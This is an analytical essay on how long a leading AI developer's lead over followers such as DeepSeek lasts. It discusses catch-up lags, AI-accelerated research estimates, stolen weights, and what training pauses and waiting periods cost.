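The follower's speed also depends on the leader's. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would too, because they would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. A month of American delay would therefore reduce the Chinese lag by less than a month.

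### A case chosen for its outcome

People discuss DeepSeek because it succeeded. Dozens of other Chinese companies were building language models in January 2025, and hardly anyone drew lessons from those that remained a year or more behind.

A leader's time alone ends when the first rival catches up, so it is reasonable to estimate the remaining time from the fastest follower, but not from that follower's best month alone. R1's 4.3-month lag behind o1-mini was one of the shortest in Epoch's series. Someone who started from GPT-4 instead would have concluded that China needs 14 months to catch up.

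A fairer test is to pick the leader's model first and count who had matched it by a fixed date. Yudkowsky's figure of five others in two years can be tested this way on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which scores 125.8 on Epoch's index. By March 2025, at least five other developers had announced models that scored higher:

| Developer | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B | above 128.8 |
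| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 134.9 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 138.7 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 139.3 |

Yudkowsky's number held for GPT-4, and so did part of his reasoning. Epoch estimates that R1 took about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute, so a weaker developer reached GPT-4's level with less compute. The GPT-4 case is better evidence for a short lead than the R1 episode alone, because it does not depend on picking a case where the follower succeeded.

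The evidence still covers only one level of ability, that of GPT-4, an ordinary commercial product that OpenAI sold to anyone who wanted it. Three of the five followers were American companies that could buy as many chips as they could afford. Nobody has observed a case in which the leader had strong reasons to stop others from catching up and the means to try.

### What equal scores leave out

R1 equalled o1 in competition mathematics but not on long tasks at a computer. Whether a follower has caught up depends on which ability would be decisive, and nobody knows that in advance. If the decisive ability is carrying out long projects without help, DeepSeek was further behind than its mathematics scores suggested.

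How much an owner can do with a model also depends on how many copies it can run. A company that can run a million copies has an advantage over one that can run only ten thousand copies of the same model. DeepSeek's trouble serving V4 in 2026 is a mild example. The number of copies matters a great deal in a contest between countries or companies, but much less for a catastrophe. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a few copies may be enough.

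In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects more broadly to Amodei, asking which abilities a country would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination. Manufacturing, energy, engineers, minerals and alliances also decide conflicts. Bauschard is right that the step from a better model to dominance is more often asserted than shown. But his objection also weakens the case for alarm about followers catching up, because if a few months' lead in models gives the leader little power, a follower gains little by closing it.

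### When AI speeds up its makers

AI now does part of the research, which is the best reason to expect the future to differ from 2025. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from this were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". It expected that leaders could eventually pull away because they can run more of the best models on their own research.

Seven months later, METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Both estimates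 come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate their later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

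What this does to a lead depends on the follower's speed as much as on the leader's. Suppose a follower is $L$ months behind at the old pace. The leader now moves at $s$ times that pace and the follower at $u$ times, and the leader needs $T$ months to reach some critical level. The follower then arrives later by

$$\text{lead} = \frac{L + sT}{u} - T$$

The table uses a seven-month lag, which is Epoch's average for Chinese models up to the end of 2025, and a critical level that the leader reaches in 12 months.

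| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Lead at the critical level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 months |
| 1.3 | 1 | 10.6 months |
| 2 | 1 | 19 months |
| 3 | 1 | 31 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 8.7 months |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 months |

If only the leader doubles its speed, its lead grows from seven months to more than a year and a half, which is the beginning of what Amodei described. If both double their speed, the lead halves, because the follower covers the same distance in half the time. So AI-aided research can make the lead much longer or much shorter than DeepSeek's record suggests.

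METR's result does not show which of these will happen, because it compares Anthropic with its own past, not with DeepSeek or Moonshot. Chinese developers can also use AI, including their own open-weight models, in their research. They have fewer chips to run it on, and their models are some months behind, so their speed-up is probably smaller. If a follower worked at one and a half times its old pace, the lead would grow only slightly.

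Outsiders will find it hard to do better than this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes that knowing its methods would help its followers, which is a reason to think those methods had not fully spread by then. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

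### Stolen weights

A group that stole a model's parameters could end a lead of any length without learning how the leader trained the model, repeating the research or buying chips for a training run. It would need only enough chips to run the model. The lag would then depend on how well the leader guarded its files, not on progress in algorithms or restrictions on training chips.

DeepSeek's record provides no evidence about the risk that a spy agency will steal the parameters of a leader's model. The accusations against the company concern the outputs of American models, not their parameters. V3 and R1 show how fast a capable company can rebuild what a leader has built, but a spy agency might catch up faster by stealing it.

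### What a six-week pause costs

A pause for safety work often shortens a leader's lead by less than the length of the pause, which matters if a leader is only months ahead and worries that it has no time for safety. The example here shows why by splitting a seven-month lag into three parts. The three months for training are Epoch AI's rough figure, and the other two numbers are invented.

| What the follower does | Time |
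|---|---|
| Learns of the leader's result and decides to pursue it | 1 month |
| Rebuilds the method | 3 months |
| Trains and releases its own model | 3 months |

Now suppose the leader stops for six weeks, or 1.4 months.

If the leader pauses for six weeks before it has the result, and the follower actually depends on learning of that result, the follower has nothing to copy until the leader resumes. Both then get there six weeks later than they would have, so everyone gains six weeks and the lead is still seven months.

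If the leader stops after announcing the result but before using it, the follower is already at work, so the lead falls by one fifth, to 5.6 months. The loss is the same if the follower was going to find the method by itself, because its schedule then doesn't depend on what the leader does.

Real followers are somewhere in between, as DeepSeek probably was with o1.

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym,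 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

By those figures, the delay could use up at most an eighth to a quarter of Anthropic's lead over China, while it could use up half of a three-month lead over another American company. The main drawback of pausing alone is therefore losing ground to the nearest rival, which is American. If a second American company took first place while Anthropic waited, the American lead over China would shrink by less than six weeks, or not at all.

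Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research, so one model may reach customers six weeks late with much less effect on when AI becomes dangerous. Researchers can keep finding better methods during the delay and use them in the later run. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

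For that reason, the pause requires little sacrifice but also gains little time. Its value depends mostly on what Anthropic does for security and alignment in those weeks. Outsiders can't tell whether the pause is genuine. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company had finished one round of training and was moving its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a public claim if it were false.

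### How much time would be enough

Amodei has also proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly better model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimated the effects of a waiting period, and so did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The table gives the delay to each milestone.

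| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. The delays are modest because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

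If the United States has a seven-month lead, a 126-day delay would leave it almost three months ahead, even if China did not slow down. So the short lag does not rule out a precautionary delay of that length. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that America's advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the country has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz agrees, though he is otherwise critical of Amodei's essay.

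The lag is a serious obstacle only for someone who thinks making AI safe would take much longer. In September 2026, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two", which is more than the whole measured lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very low would take many years, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If that failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build such AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asks instead for laws that slow the American companies, along with export controls and talks with China.

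In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies took a position between the two. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they said that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

Yudkowsky, Lifland and Amodei all expect others to follow the leader fairly soon, but Yudkowsky recommends a pivotal act, Lifland a negotiated pause, and Amodei a managed slowdown. They disagree about how hard it is to make powerful AI safe and whether China would keep an agreement. DeepSeek's speed in 2025 isn't evidence about either question.
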